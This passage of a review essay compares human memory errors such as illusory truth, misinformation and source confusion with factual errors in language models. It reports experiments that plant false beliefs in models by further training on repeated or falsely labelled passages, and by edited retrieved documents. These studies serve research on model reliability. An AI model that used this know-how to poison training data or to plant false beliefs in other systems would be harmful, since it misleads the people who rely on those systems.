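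Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. In their main example, a model had to decide whether a musician was Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, given that he was associated with Warner Bros. Records, which is true of both, and not with the All-Stars, which rules out Clapton. The model chose Clapton. They argue that the training text ties the record label more strongly to Clapton than to Stewart, and that this association outweighed the fact that ruled Clapton out.

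The researchers first blanked out individual keywords in the scientist questions and measured how much the model's preference between the two names changed. Then they had the model describe each scientist and counted how often it mentioned the keyword. The model mentioned it much more often for one scientist than for the other, even when it was true of both. The difference was 34 percentage points in questions the model got wrong and 32 points in questions it got right, so strong associations are about as common behind correct answers. Keywords conflicted slightly more often in the errors. The two keywords in a pair favored different scientists in 19.3% of pairs for wrong answers, compared with 13.7% for right answers.

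In their final experiment, the researchers changed the associations themselves by giving three existing models further training on text about 50 invented pairs of people. The people in each pair had several facts in common, but one shared fact appeared more often with the first person and another appeared more often with the second. The researchers then measured how much a model's preference shifted depending on which fact the question mentioned. At the maximum imbalance, the shift was 0.23 for Qwen2.5, 0.06 for Llama-3.2 and 0.56 for Ministral-3, compared with 0.03 or less when there was no imbalance. All three shifts were in the predicted direction, though Llama-3.2's was small. Because the experiment measured preferences, it does not show how many more wrong answers the imbalance would cause.

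### From errors back to the training text

Sun and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from a wrong answer and searching for the part of the prompt most strongly associated with it. Their method replaces random words in hundreds of copies of the prompt and checks which of the remaining words tend to be present when the model repeats the error. To confirm the result, they kept only the words the method had picked out and replaced the rest of the prompt with other text, some of it random.

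When the researchers kept half of the prompt, the same error came back 42.5% of the time in Olmo-7B and 46.5% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. With the best standard method for finding influential words, the rates were 27.5% and 19.8%. In one case, they had asked GPT-4o to summarize a paper from its web address alone, and it instead described a famous paper on the Adam optimization method. Fragments of the address still led it to bring up Adam, even when they were surrounded by gibberish.

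Olmo's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could search it for these triggers and errors. For each pair, they calculated what share of the documents containing the trigger also contained the error. The correlation between this share and how reliably the trigger reproduced the error was 0.72.

That is almost the same as the 0.73 for people, but the similarity means little because the studies chose their items differently. The psychologists chose each lure before measuring how many people recalled it, while Sun and colleagues started with errors the model had already made and measured how reproducible they were. Their result links errors to the training text in the direction from cue to answer, as in the human measure. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted from the training text which questions Olmo would get wrong.

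### What co-occurrence counts stand for

Another objection to this kind of evidence is that co-occurrence counts reflect many properties of text at once. Two names may appear in the same documents because they belong to the same topic, are both famous, or have similar meanings. Documents in the Olmo analysis ran to about 4,000 tokens, so a trigger and an error could both appear in one without being related. Co-occurrence is also usually a good guide to the truth, since Paris appears with France largely because it is the capital. Any of these could produce a correlation between counts and errors.

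The same problem appears in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked GPT-5 and three other models factual questions. For each question, they took the Wikipedia articles that mentioned either the things in the question or those in the model's answer, and calculated what share mentioned both. As this overlap rose, the models rated their answers as more certain and gave the same answer more consistently over ten attempts. One would expect such consistency from a false memory rather than a guess. But the finding does not establish that overlap makes the answers wrong more often.

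The best reply to the objection comes from corpora in which researchers set the associations themselves. Zhang and colleagues used random tokens, which have no topic, fame or meaning, and still found that errors rose with relative frequency. Wang and colleagues used more natural text. They invented 20,000 people and trained models on biographies of half of them, each in 50 wordings. They also set the probability that a person's surname determined attributes such as birthplace or employer. When the surname did not determine an attribute, they picked it at random.

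As the link with surnames became stronger, the models recalled fewer facts about people in the training text. When the researchers asked about people who were not in it, the models more often gave confident answers that fitted the surname, even after extra training to reply "I don't know". The researchers changed only the strength of the link and kept the number of biographies per person and the range of topics the same.

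Hutchison and Balota reached roughly this position in studies of people, by changing the theme of a list while holding association constant. Both sets of experiments show that association *can* cause errors, but not how many of the errors people meet in everyday use come from it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet measure the popularity of real-world knowledge precisely.

### Relative strength and rarity

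Models clearly get some obscure facts wrong because they have seen them too rarely, but rarity can't explain the rise in errors that Zhang and colleagues found. In the statements they used for further training, the less popular side of each pair always had just one statement, while the popular side had between 2 and 100, so the obscure fact did not become less frequent as errors rose. Wang and colleagues' biographies support the same conclusion, because every person in them was equally well covered.

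The two explanations are not entirely separate, because rarity is part of relative popularity. If *m* is the number of statements of the popular fact and *n* the number of statements of the obscure one, then

log P = log m − log n

According to the overshadowing law, halving the coverage of the obscure fact should harm accuracy as much as doubling the coverage of its rival. If only rarity mattered, the rival's coverage would make no difference. Researchers could test this on a model with public training text by measuring both facts' coverage for several thousand questions, then checking whether the rival's coverage improves predictions of the model's errors after accounting for the obscure fact's coverage. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report such a comparison on natural text, so it is unclear whether the law predicts errors there better than rarity alone.

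Competing associations may explain only a minority of ordinary errors. Tong and colleagues sorted models' mistakes by their apparent cause. In the scientist questions where the model knew the relevant facts, 57% were cases in which a competing association seemed to override the correct one. On TriviaQA, a large set of ordinary trivia questions, the figure was only 11%. The model lacked the fact in 37% of the TriviaQA errors and had apparently learned something false in 48%. These categories are rough, and a strong association may have led the model to learn the false answer. Still, the scientist questions were designed to create competition, so high rates on them do not generalize to other questions.

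### Larger models

Larger models store more facts, which should reduce the errors that come from rarity. But the controlled experiments suggest that larger models are no less prone to overshadowing. Zhang and colleagues found that R increased with model size when the training data stayed the same. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the surname association affected models with a billion weights much as it affected models with 100 million.

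This is a problem for Nagy and colleagues' proposal that gist errors in human memory come from limited storage. If that is the cause, a model with more room should keep more of the exact details and make fewer gist errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training text more efficiently and so generalize more readily from popular facts to unpopular ones. They do not test this explanation separately, and their largest models come from different families than their smallest, so the models differ in more than size.

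Reasoning before answering appears to help more than model size does, but not reliably. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, higher reasoning effort cut the error rate by about three quarters for Claude and DeepSeek. It made little difference for GPT-5.2 and made Gemini slightly worse.

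## Repeated exposure to false statements

In the overshadowing experiments, the answer that displaced the right one was usually a true fact about something else. Training text also contains false statements, some repeated many times. Repetition makes people more likely to believe a false statement, so it may also make a model more likely to give that statement as an answer.

### The illusory truth effect

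Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave college students 60 plausible statements that few of them could have known to be true or false. One false statement, quoted in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), was that the capybara is the largest marsupial. In three sessions, each two weeks apart, the students rated how certain they were that each statement was true or false. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. The students' belief in the repeated statements rose, whether these were true or false, while their ratings of the other statements did not change. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

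The effect of repetition is reliable but modest. A 2010 meta-analysis of 51 studies by Dechêne and colleagues found that truth ratings for the same statements were 0.39 standard deviations higher after repetition than before. Repeated statements were rated 0.53 standard deviations higher than new ones in the same test. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing from the literature, and estimated the effect at 0.37 after correcting for this.

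Paraphrasing a statement increased belief in it about as much as repeating it word for word. What people did when they first saw the statement mattered more. Repetition had an effect of 0.42 if they had done an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statement was, but only 0.10 if they had judged whether it was true. If the experimenters had indicated that a statement was false, repetition made people believe it slightly less.

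Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repeating a false statement, such as "The leopard is the fastest land animal," raised participants' belief in it even when they knew the fact it contradicted. Most researchers had assumed that repetition works only on statements people cannot check against what they know.

### Fluency, knowledge and the number of repetitions

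The usual explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is fluency, or how easy a statement feels to process. A statement is easier to read and understand the second time, and people take this ease as a sign that it is true. Statements in easy-to-read lettering also seem truer, even without repetition. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned to associate ease with falsehood instead, and the effect reversed.

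The fluency account does not settle when people consult their knowledge. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues compared two possibilities. Let *K* be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant fact, *F* the probability that they go by fluency, and *G* the probability that they guess "true" when they have neither to go on. The probability of calling a false statement true is then:

Fluency first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

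Knowledge first: (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

Suppose K is 0.9 and G is 0.5. If a new statement has no fluency (F = 0), both formulas give 5%. If repetition raises F to 0.3, the first formula gives 33.5% and the second gives 6.5%. Repetition should therefore have a large effect on well-known facts if fluency is used before knowledge, and very little effect if knowledge is used first.

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that the fluency-first version fitted their data better. But *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) improved both versions and found that they explained the existing data about equally well. Two new experiments with 324 people, designed to distinguish between the versions, favored the knowledge-first one. The first experiment included statements that people very clearly know to be false. Knowledge probably protects people from such obvious falsehoods,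 but much less from those they could detect with some thought.

Most experiments repeat a statement only a few times. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and asked them a week later to rate how true each one was, from 1 to 6. In an earlier experiment with up to nine repetitions, the average rating was 3.76 for new statements and 4.49 for repeated ones. Ratings kept rising with each repetition, but by less each time, roughly following the logarithm of *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of earlier exposures. On this curve, the first exposure adds as much as the next two together, or the four after those.

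### Predictions for training

If training works like the first session of these experiments, repeating a false statement in the training text should make a model give the false answer more often, even when it previously answered correctly. The first few repetitions should have the largest effect, and paraphrases should work about as well as exact copies. The model should also assign the false answer a higher probability than the right one, rather than assigning the two similar probabilities.

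One human experiment is a closer comparison because it had people answer questions rather than rate statements. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions and two weeks later had them read stories containing errors, such as that Franklin invented the light bulb. In a later test, people gave some of these errors as answers, including to questions they had answered correctly before.

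The frequency of false statements is also a much simpler reason to expect false answers from a model. If 30% of the statements about a fact are false, a model that has learned only these frequencies will give the false version a probability of 30%. Testing whether early repetitions count for more, and whether existing knowledge protects against false statements, is therefore more informative than showing that false answers increase with repetition.

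### Training on false answers

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, took general-knowledge questions from the same published norms that Fazio, Brashier and colleagues used, and added some on mathematics, chemistry and translation. They paired each right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as Paris with Marseille, or a hockey puck with a ball. For 52 of these facts, they produced passages in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts and other kinds of text. In one of the false versions, a hockey coach gives tips on handling the rubber ball.

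They then gave four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, continued pretraining on these passages. Continued pretraining means training a finished model further on its original task of predicting the next token. The false versions made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the passages. The total amount of text stayed about the same, so adding false passages meant removing true ones. Judging by the training settings, each model saw roughly 900 passages per fact.

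The researchers sorted the models' written answers into correct, false and unclear. They also measured the preference between the two answers directly, as

ΔLL = log p(correct answer) − log p(false answer)

If a model gives Paris a probability of 0.6 and Marseille 0.03, the difference in log probability is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. A negative difference means the model prefers Marseille. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer at each dose. It also shows the 3-billion-weight model's average odds between the two answers, based on the first token of each, and the odds a model would give if it copied the frequencies in the text.

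| False passages | False answers, all models | Average odds, 3-billion model | Odds from copying frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 20 to 55 to 1 for the truth | 9 to 1 for the truth |
| 50% | 27–33% | 4.5 to 1 for the falsehood | Even |
| 90% | Over 55% | 90 to 1 for the falsehood | 9 to 1 for the falsehood |
| 100% | Over 55%, up to 64% | **1,500 to 1 for the falsehood** | No true passages |

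Tests with several kinds of question showed that the models had learned the false answers, and not only as fixed sentences. But the rate of false answers is close to what the models would produce by repeating each answer as often as it appeared in the training passages. At the 10% dose, the 3-billion-weight model gave 64% correct answers, 8% false ones and 28% unclear ones. Excluding the unclear answers, 11% were false, almost the same as the share of false passages. At the 50% dose, about 30% of answers were unclear, and a little over 40% of the clear ones were false.

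The effect at low doses does not match the human curve. A dose of 10% meant about 90 false passages per fact, over three times the largest number of repetitions in Hassan and Barber's experiment, yet it produced few false answers, probably because the true version appeared nine times as often. People in illusory truth experiments usually see only one version of a statement, so a fair comparison would vary the number of false passages while keeping the number of true ones fixed. The results at the highest doses are closer to the human curve, since going from 90% to 100% changed the answers little, but the rate of false answers was already high and had less room to rise.

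The models' preferences also changed abruptly, staying the same for long stretches of training and then shifting quickly. When all the passages were false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 80 passages per fact, whereas a single earlier exposure is enough to raise people's truth ratings. However, some of the abruptness may come from the scoring. If a model's odds move slowly from 20:1 in favor of Paris to 20:1 in favor of Marseille, a measure that records only which answer is more likely will show a sudden flip.

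The share of unclear answers stayed between 25% and 35% at most doses, and Churina and colleagues conclude that the false answers replaced the true ones instead of making the models uncertain. This would fit the human pattern, but "unclear" covered any answer that matched neither option, including badly formatted ones, so a steady share doesn't rule out growing uncertainty. The odds are better evidence, because they show that the 3-billion-weight model strongly preferred the false answers at the highest dose.

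Concrete, common facts shifted most, while specialized facts and those tied to a particular time were more stable. This agrees with Fazio, Brashier and colleagues' finding that knowledge offers little protection, and it is hard to reconcile with the knowledge-first account. But a model that starts with a strong preference for the right answer also has more room to shift away from it. The pattern also had exceptions, such as the question about the fastest animal, which concerns common knowledge but was among the most stable in nearly every run.

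A larger problem is that the training text contained almost nothing except passages about these 52 facts. Early in training, the 7-billion-weight model still gave fluent explanations for its new answers, such as that helium has the atomic number 4 because it has four protons. Later, its explanations broke down, and in one case it just wrote "5 × 6 = 25" ten times. In ordinary training, a false statement appears among billions of unrelated sentences, and its effect can fade between exposures. The experiment shows that repeated falsehoods can replace a fact the model has already learned, but the amounts it used are a poor guide to how many repetitions this would take in ordinary training text.

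### True and false versions in equal numbers

Churina and colleagues' models had already learned many of the right answers, so it is hard to tell whether a model tends to favor correct answers when its training text contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch on text in which each of 5,000 mathematics problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, the errors were random and differed from one wrong solution to the next. In another, they were systematic, with a single false rule producing all the errors for a given type of problem.

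Measuring a preference for the truth is harder than it looks. Suppose that a problem can go wrong in ten ways and the model can't predict which error will appear. If it copies the frequencies in the text, it gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error 5%. The correct solution then beats any one error by ten to one, although the model has no preference for the truth. Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the possible errors:

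Share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)]

A model that copies frequencies will score exactly 50%, however many errors are possible.

With random errors, correct solutions had a share of 59.0% in a model with 86 million weights. The share would have been 77.6% if they had been compared only with errors that appeared in the text. With systematic errors, the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% after adjusting for differences in length, so the model did not favor correct solutions. Smaller models did not favor them on this text even with random errors, but on a second set of problems, models with as few as 12 million weights did.

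Random errors do worse partly because they split the probability among themselves, so the correct solution can rank first without being any more probable than before. When it had to write out solutions, the 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of the problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with systematic ones.

Competition between errors cannot explain the extra nine points in the share, because the measure already adds the errors together. Krestnikov originally proposed that training favors whatever is easiest to compress, and one false rule takes much less room to store than thousands of separate errors. But when he lengthened the false rule from 1 constant to 64, the share of correct solutions did not rise. He no longer presents compression as an established explanation, although it remains in the paper's title.

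Whether the model could predict the error did matter. In a further experiment, Krestnikov drew the wrong answers for each problem from a fixed set. When he picked them at random, the correct solutions had a share of 54.9% in a model with 474 million weights. When a digit in the problem determined the wrong answer, so that the model could learn the pattern, the share fell to 43.4%. The difference held in models with up to 3 billion weights. The models may have moved toward the false pattern, or they may only have become less confident in the truth, since the correct solution still beat the particular wrong answer that the pattern selected. In an unexplained exception to the main result, one simple false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in each problem, lost to the truth by 55.6% to 44.4%.

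Models readily prefer a systematic error when it is more common than the truth. When such errors made up 60% of the solutions in the text, models preferred them in 72% of pairs, and at 80% this rose to 90%. Random errors must outnumber correct solutions by much more before models prefer them. With four random errors for every correct solution, copying frequencies would give correct solutions a 20% share, but their actual share was 36.1%.

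In factual text, the nearest equivalent of a systematic error is probably the same wrong answer every time, as in Churina and colleagues' passages. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs in which he had changed names consistently, for example turning every "France" into "Japan". These models preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. So a hundred pages giving the same wrong date should do more damage than a hundred pages giving different wrong dates, and popular misconceptions mostly repeat the same error. There is some reason to expect the same of people. Ye and colleagues describe a proposal that repetition makes statements seem truer only if they agree in meaning, not if they merely mention the same things.

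### Repetition within a prompt

Some researchers have tried to reproduce the illusory truth effect without any training, by repeating statements in the prompt. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,000 people with 1,000 participants simulated by a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Each participant rated 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful they were), then rated a second set of 32, half of which were repeated from the first.

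Exposure raised the truth rating of a statement in the middle of the six-point truth scale by 0.26 in people and 0.54 in GPT-3. It did not raise the other ratings in either. It also had no effect when participants had already rated the statement for truth in the first round, which matches the small effect that Ye and colleagues report for such designs.

This was a striking match for its time, but the second prompt listed the earlier statements with GPT-3's ratings, so GPT-3 didn't have to remember anything. When it had already rated a statement's truth, it could repeat that rating, which would explain the missing effect without any similarity to people. Griffin and colleagues considered exposing the model to the statements through further training instead, but thought this would be more like learning facts at school.

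Later models behave inconsistently. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, September 2026), four models played social media users. Each model saw five news feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed. It then rated that statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale. The table gives the average difference in rating between repeated and new statements.

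| Model | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | **+0.98** | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | **+1.01** | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

Bouleimen and colleagues count only Gemma as showing a clear illusory truth effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. Most of that increase may still not be specific to truth, since Gemma's ratings of importance and sentiment also rose considerably. Repetition raised all of Qwen's ratings, importance most of all. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell, and GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly. The surrounding posts accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the statements did. All four models are small, so larger ones may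 behave differently.

These results concern prompt memory, so they don't bear directly on training. A model with all five copies of a post in its prompt may treat the repetition as a sign of importance, popularity or spam. Both Churina and colleagues' study and this one used Qwen2.5-7B, but its higher ratings for repeated posts don't explain why further training changed its answers.

### Whether fluency has a counterpart in a model

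The closest thing to fluency in a language model is the probability it gives to the words of a statement. Repetition in training raises this probability, much as it makes a statement easier for a person to read. But people use fluency as evidence when they decide whether a statement is true, whereas a model's answer to a question is determined by the probability itself, with no separate decision about truth. Saying that a model answered "Marseille" because that answer had become fluent therefore means only that it had become probable.

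Referential theory, another explanation of the illusory truth effect, may be easier to apply to language models. It holds that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, and Ye and colleagues present it as compatible with the fluency account. Training on false passages plausibly strengthens the link between "capital of France" and "Marseille" in a similar way, while the older link to "Paris" may remain.

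Churina and colleagues found a possible example of this by estimating which answer each layer of a model favored. After training on false statements, most of the 36 layers in one model still favored "cheetah" as the fastest animal, and only the last ten or so switched to "tiger". This resembles what happens when a person knows the right answer but accepts the wrong one. However, the pattern in the earlier layers varied widely between questions, and only the late shift toward the false answer was consistent.

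Fluency could still have a separate role when a model judges a statement instead of answering a question. The model then predicts a word such as "true" or "false", and that prediction could depend partly on how probable the statement itself was. The prompt experiments give some reason to doubt that this happens automatically. Language models generally assign a higher probability to text that has already appeared in the prompt. If their judgments automatically depended on this probability, all four of Bouleimen and colleagues' models should have rated the repeated statements as truer, but two showed little or no increase.

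A better test would copy the experiment in which people learned to associate ease of processing with falsehood. Researchers could train a model on examples in which familiar-sounding statements are usually false and unfamiliar ones are usually true, then ask it to rate the truth of new statements on other subjects. If it began to rate statements as less true when it assigned them higher probability, it would be using probability as a cue to truth, as people use ease of processing.

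## Confusion about where information came from

How much to believe a repeated statement depends partly on who made it. People often remember what they read but not whether they read it in a newspaper or a novel, so they can later believe something they would have dismissed at the time. Training text also mixes newspapers with novels, so language models may make the same mistake.

### The source monitoring framework

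*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) proposes that memories usually have no label giving their source, so people infer the source from what a memory is like. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the effort of imagining. Someone who clearly remembers the bitter taste of a pill will probably conclude that they took it rather than just thought about taking it. People can also check a memory against other knowledge, for example by concluding that they imagined a conversation because they have never met the other person.

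Confusion should therefore be most common between sources that leave similar memories. An encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, gives the example of a person trying to remember whether they read a story about an alien invasion in a tabloid or a news magazine. Both are print on a page, so the person has to judge mostly by how plausible the story is. In the second step of activation-monitoring theory, a person makes the same kind of judgment when deciding whether they heard *sleep* or only thought of it.

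### Misleading questions and imagined photographs

In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed 195 students slides of a red Datsun that stopped at a sign, turned right and knocked down a pedestrian. About half saw a stop sign and the rest saw a yield sign. The students then answered 20 questions, one of which mentioned either the sign they had seen or the other one. Twenty minutes later, they had to choose between a slide with a stop sign and a slide with a yield sign. 75% chose correctly if the question had named the right sign, but only 41% did if it had named the wrong one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Psychologists call this drop in accuracy the misinformation effect.

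In a larger experiment, some students got the misleading question just before the test, between 20 minutes and a week after the slides. Only 31.5% of them chose correctly, and they were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

The students may have remembered the right sign but gone along with the question. To check, Loftus and colleagues let another group say afterwards that they had seen one sign and read about the other. Of the 17 misled people who chose the wrong sign, only two said this. *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026) repeated the larger experiment online, using a car accident filmed in a video game and false statements from other witnesses. The effect was smaller when participants had more answers to choose from and bet points on their choice, but it did not disappear. Going along with the suggestion therefore seems to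 explain part of the effect.

People also mistake things they imagined for things they saw. Gonsalves, Reber and colleagues (2004), in *Neural Evidence That Vivid Imagining Can Lead to False Remembering*, had 11 people read the names of 350 objects and picture each one. A photograph of the object followed half of the names. About 20 minutes later, the participants said they had seen photographs of 74% of the objects that had been shown, 27% of those they had only imagined and 6% of new objects. Brain regions involved in visual imagery had been more active for the imagined objects that people later said they had seen. This fits the framework, since a vivid image should leave a memory more like that of a photograph, but the sample was very small.

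Repetition makes this kind of error more common. Goff and Roediger (1998), in *Imagination inflation for action events*, asked people to imagine simple actions (such as breaking a toothpick) one, three or five times. The more often people imagined an action, the more likely they were to later remember performing it.

### What next-word training records about sources

A satirical newspaper's name at the start of an article helps a model in training predict the jokes that follow, so the model can learn how satire differs from news. But the resulting change to the weights does not record which article caused it. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes the methods researchers need to trace an answer back to training text. Researchers can estimate the influence of documents from the finished model or put identifying marks in the text beforehand.

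*The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that developers often train models on large numbers of documents without information about their origin, so models have to tell sources apart mainly by style. This is quite close to how people infer the source of a memory from its qualities.

The consequences are easier to see in a simplified formula. Suppose that a model answers a question as the different kinds of source in its training text would, giving more weight to the kinds that the question resembles:

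P(claim | question) = Σ P(source | question) × P(claim | question, source)

The sum has one term for each kind of source. For example, news reports might make a certain false claim about a politician 1% of the time, and satirical articles 60% of the time. If the question's wording suggests an 80% chance of news and a 20% chance of satire, the model will make the false claim 12.8% of the time. If the wording suggests a 99% chance of news, the figure falls to about 1.6%. A model can therefore avoid repeating most satire without any record of where it read a claim, as long as it recognizes which kind of text fits the question and has seen enough text of that kind about the politician.

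### Predictions about fiction, retractions and citations

If models confuse sources as people do, they should sometimes state as fact what their training text presented as fiction, satire or rumor. Berberette and colleagues suggest that a model trained on both medical literature and stories might mix the two in a medical answer. The framework also predicts more errors when the text resembles factual writing, so satire that imitates a news report should cause more errors than a fairy tale, even if the model has seen both equally often.

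Retracted research should be the hardest case, because a retracted paper has the same style as a sound one, and the retraction notice is often a separate document that the model may not connect to the paper.

These errors could also occur simply because a false claim appears more often than its correction in the training data. A model that can correctly attribute a claim to a satirical site, but still states it as fact when asked a plain question, would be evidence of source confusion.

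The last prediction is that models will give the wrong source for a claim, or invent one, when someone asks for a citation.

### Training on text labeled as false or fictional

Adding the missing labels to the training text does not reliably solve the problem. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) further trained models on documents that made a claim and also flagged it as false. The models came to treat the claim as true. This happened in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, and labeling the claims as fictional did not prevent it.

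One of the claims was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won Olympic gold in the 100 meters. According to a news report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the effect persisted when the documents repeated the warning many times or presented the claim as coming from a debunked conspiracy website. The models still answered that Sheeran would easily win a race against a user who runs 100 meters in 12 seconds.

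People do better in comparable experiments on repetition, where a statement became slightly less believable if it was marked as false when they first saw it. Mayne and colleagues argue that training favors solutions in which the model treats the claim as true. A model can learn the claim together with its negation, but further training tends to undo this.

It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary fiction. In an online discussion of *Negation Neglect*, one reader asked whether a novel about Sheeran winning a medal would have the same effect if nobody had written that the medal was fictional. Models do not usually describe Sherlock Holmes as a real detective, presumably because much other text calls him a fictional character. The danger is probably greater with novels and satirical articles that nobody discusses elsewhere.

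### Learning which sources to trust

Other experiments show that models can learn to treat sources differently. An early one, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2024), replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. The training text contained definitions of the aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and separate questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did.

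The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The tags meant nothing in themselves, so the model must have learned the difference in the first stage. The effect was small, but it grew with model size and with how consistently the tag indicated reliability.

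When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one. This result does not fit the others, and they could not explain it. It suggests that the model had learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one.

The contrast with *Negation Neglect* may arise because the two kinds of label differed in how much they helped the model predict. In the first stage of the alias experiment, the tag showed whether a definition would help the model answer questions about that alias, and this rule held for many aliases. A warning attached to the Sheeran story helps predict little beyond that story. This is only a possible explanation, because no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of label on the same false claims, as far as these studies report.

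Developers could also keep real source labels in the training text. *MAPLE* (2026) did this with news articles and found that including information such as web addresses during pretraining gave a modest but consistent benefit over supplying it only with the question. However, the experiment tested questions whose right answer differs between countries, not the ability to tell true claims from false ones. *MAPLE* suggests trying the same method with publication dates and types of source.

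### Invented and misassigned citations

In people, source amnesia means remembering a fact but forgetting which real source it came from. Berberette and colleagues apply the term to invented citations, but people who confuse sources usually pick another source they know. An invented paper looks more like the errors that Kalai and colleagues expect when a model lacks a fact. Most papers appear rarely in training text, while the format of a citation appears constantly, so a model can easily learn the format without learning which citation is right.

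Citing a real paper for a claim made in a different one is closer to source confusion. But association may still be the cause, as it seems to have been when DeepSeek-V3 credited Kaplan with someone else's paper on scaling laws. An overall rate of false citations would therefore be weak evidence about source monitoring unless invented papers were counted separately from misassigned ones. It would also help to know whether the misassigned papers resembled the right ones in subject and style, as the framework predicts.

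Models can be trained to link facts to their sources. *Beyond URLs* (2025), a paper about adding source information to pretraining, cites a 2024 method called source-aware training. This method attaches an identifier to each document and teaches the model to give the identifier along with its answer.

### Words a model was given and words it produced

Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a human test of it for six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. In some trials, the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second one. In others, it received only the first word and had to supply the second. It then had to identify whether the second word had come from the user or from itself.

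When this question came right after each pair, the models recognized their own words 100% of the time. Their accuracy on words they had been given ranged from 47.9%, about chance, to 100%. Many of these errors began when a model failed to repeat the word correctly. A model that had written a different word was much more likely to misjudge where the word came from.

In a second experiment, the models went through all the pairs before answering any questions about sources, as people do in the human version. This reversed the pattern. Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 76% of the words the user had supplied but only 38% of their own, attributing the rest to the user. People doing word-pair tasks also tend to mistake their own words for words they were given.

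Some of this was a general preference for one answer. Without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 conversations. Corrective feedback brought accuracy on both kinds of word to about 57%, but partly by making the models worse at recognizing the words they had been given.

These results concern prompt memory, since the conversation still contained every word. The task was also slightly confusing because the models had to repeat the words they received. Those words appeared in both the user's turn and the model's, while the words a model generated appeared only in its own. The results show that a model can lose track of a source even when the prompt records it, but they don't show what happens to sources in training text. The six models are also much less capable than the best current ones.

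### Retrieved documents and stored knowledge

Chatbots that search the web have another source problem. If a model answers "Paris" after reading a document that names Paris, it may have used the document or its stored knowledge. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. They found questions that a model could answer without a document, then gave it a passage edited to support a different answer, such as Rome. The table shows how a small Llama model responded to 113 of these questions.

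| Passage in the prompt | Stored answer | Replacement answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the stored answer | 99.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Supports the replacement | 31.0% | **63.7%** | 5.3% |
| Supports the replacement, paraphrased | 34.5% | **64.6%** | 0.9% |
| Supports the replacement, words shuffled | 60.2% | 31.9% | 8.0% |
| Supports both answers | 64.6% | 7.1% | 28.3% |
| Unrelated | 88.5% | 7.1% | 4.4% |

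Shuffling the words destroyed most of the passage's meaning, yet the model still gave the replacement answer almost a third of the time. A document may therefore influence the model partly through the words it contains rather than what it states, which is closer to association than to trust in a source. The overall rates also depend heavily on the questions. On a second set, the same model followed the passage 94% of the time.

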